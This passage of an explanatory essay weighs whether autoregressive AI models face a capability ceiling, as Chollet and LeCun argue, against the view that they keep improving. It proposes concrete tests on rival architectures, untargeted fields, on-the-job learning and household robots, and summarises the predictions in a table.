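A JEPA could get zero error by giving every scene the same numbers, so the training method has to prevent that. To act, the system searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

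In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, the company reported that a robot arm controlled by its model V-JEPA 2 could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new settings 65% to 80% of the time. The model had learned from more than a million hours of video and only about 62 hours of robot recordings. That is impressively little robot data, but Meta did not compare the model with an autoregressive one given the same data and computing power.

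LeCun can now afford a proper comparison between an autoregressive model and a rival, since his company has raised a reported $1 billion, according to Dina. A reasonable test would compare the two models at three budgets, each ten times the last. It would count against the continuation view if the rival's lead grew with each increase while the autoregressive model hardly improved, and against the ceiling view if the autoregressive model kept improving at all three budgets.

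### A field with no targeted training

Both views accept that models improve at the work developers train them for. In the interview, Patel asked why novelty should matter if developers can train a model on everything. Chollet replied that they can't, because the world changes every day and the range of possible tasks is endless. If he is right, a model should do poorly in each new field until somebody supplies practice material for it. The continuation view expects general improvements to carry over to new fields.

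OpenAI's cybersecurity results give some indication of how much novelty matters. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new version. (OpenAI briefly changed the 5.5% to 11.5%, and TNW reported that it was considering changing it back.) The newer flaws may have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Astra's score on the new version was at least three times Sol's, whichever figure for Sol is correct, although the new flaws were still new cases in a familiar field.

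WeirdML comes closer to what is needed because developers had apparently not targeted it. Epoch AI found that scores on it rose steadily but did not accelerate, which fits slower progress outside developers' main targets better than no progress there. However, WeirdML is also a programming test.

A better test would use an obscure field for which nobody sells practice data, such as assessing the condition of church organs from surveyors' notes. An independent group would write the tasks, keep the field secret and try each new model on them. The results would support the continuation view if, within 18 months, new models closed half of the gap between the first model's score and that of professionals. They would support Chollet's account if scores stayed flat while the same models improved quickly elsewhere. Because the field would be secret during the test, the developers would have to confirm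 at the end that they had not trained for it.

### Learning a new job

A new employee gets better by doing the work, but most language models have fixed parameters once they are in use, so an agent has to learn from notes, earlier files and other material its scaffold provides. In 2024 Chollet considered fixed parameters a central weakness. When Patel pointed out that Jack Cole's small model had reached 35% on the first ARC-AGI test, Chollet replied that the model adjusted its parameters to each puzzle, and that such models scored 1% or 2% without this step.

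Some supporters of the ceiling view would therefore expect an agent to stop improving on the job early, once it has more experience than its notes can usefully hold. Supporters of the continuation view would expect better memory tools, or occasional retraining on the agent's own work, to keep the agent improving. ARC-AGI-3 offers some evidence for this, since its later levels require lessons from the earlier ones and Astra evidently retained them. The evidence is limited because people can finish most of the games in a few minutes, while a job takes weeks to learn.

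The obvious experiment is to give an agent and some new employees the same job for four weeks, with the same files and corrections. It should measure how much each learns as well as how well each performs at the end. If experienced staff make errors on 5% of tasks, a new employee who goes from 30% to 15% has closed 60% of the gap. An agent that goes from 20% to 14% makes fewer errors at the end but has learned less, because it has closed only 40% of its gap.

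Running a second copy of the agent, with its memory wiped every day, would show whether the agent improved only because the tasks became easier. The agent would pass if it closed as much of its gap as the typical new employee does. If successive models scored higher on the first day but kept failing this test, that would be good evidence of a limit on learning from experience.

### Household robots and driving

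LeCun bases his case most heavily on physical tasks. In his keynote, he said that companies have billions of hours of driving recordings, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He said the cars that come close to driving themselves within a limited area depend on a lot of hand-built engineering, including explicit models of the world.

A robot or car tests autoregressive models only if such a model chooses its actions. This is possible in principle, since Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) output a robot arm's movements as tokens. Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry paying passengers in several American cities, would not refute LeCun if hand-built systems make most of their decisions. A household robot that planned with a JEPA would support him.

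Engineers could put a robot controlled by a token-writing model into 100 homes it has never seen and have it clear the table and load the dishwasher. It would pass if it succeeded in 95 of them without breaking anything or getting help. A person would first operate the same robot remotely in each home to check that the hardware can do the job. LeCun would presumably give the model little chance of passing by the end of 2029. Someone who expects no ceiling in any field should give it a much better chance, but someone who defends the continuation view only for desk work has no reason to predict either result.

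For driving, a test could compare the car with human drivers in a city that is new to them and for which the car has no detailed map. It should also record how much practice the system had. A car that drove well after another billion hours of recordings would show that there was no ceiling on driving ability, but LeCun could still say that it learned far less efficiently than a teenager.

### What a better rival or a stalled score would mean

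If a JEPA robot clears 80% of tables and an autoregressive robot trained with the same computing power and data clears 60%, the JEPA robot is better at that level of training. The autoregressive robot might still reach 80% with ten times as much training. There would be evidence of a ceiling only if its success rate stayed near 60% as computing power and data increased. A technology can be replaced before it reaches its limit, as when railways switched to diesel while engineers could still have built better steam locomotives. If the JEPA robot failed, that wouldn't show that autoregressive models will keep improving, because both methods could have limits.

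A stall in scores is ambiguous too. Developers might run short of money and stop enlarging their training runs, in which case one larger run would show whether gains were still available. They might lack good data for a particular field, in which case new data would raise the scores. The test might also contain errors. If 5% of its answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 95%, and experts would have to examine the failures to tell whether the key or the model was wrong.

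A single test can give a misleading picture of progress. From Sol to Astra, the score rose only from 97.5% to 98.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and from 92.5% to 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and both models scored 61 points on Artificial Analysis's general index. But on ARC-AGI-3, with both models in the same standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The thresholds below are suggestions, and the two sides could reasonably negotiate others before the results come in.

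| Test | Ceiling view predicts | Continuation view predicts | Results so far | Would count against the ceiling view | Would count against the continuation view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals with equal computation and data | Autoregressive models flatten while a rival keeps improving | Autoregressive models keep improving | Diffusion needs more computation but does better with scarce data; Meta's JEPA robot result had no equal-budget comparison | Steady autoregressive gains over three budgets, each ten times the last | Almost no autoregressive gain over those budgets while a rival's lead grows |
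| A field with no targeted training | Scores stay low until developers train for the field | General improvements carry over | Large gains on ARC-AGI-3 and new software flaws, but neither was clearly an untargeted field | New models close half the gap to professionals in 18 months | Flat scores for 18 months while the same models improve elsewhere |
| Learning a job in four weeks | Improvement stops early | Memory tools or retraining are enough | Astra learns short games as efficiently as people; weeks of work are a much harder test | An agent closes as much of its gap as a typical new employee | Agents keep learning far less than new employees, even as first-day scores rise |
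| Household robots and driving | Token-writing models fail in unfamiliar places | They succeed, if the view covers physical work | LeCun still sees no general household robot or car that drives everywhere | A token-writing model succeeds in 95 of 100 new homes by the end of 2029, or matches newcomers driving in an unmapped city | Models fail where people operating the same machines succeed, and more training does not help |
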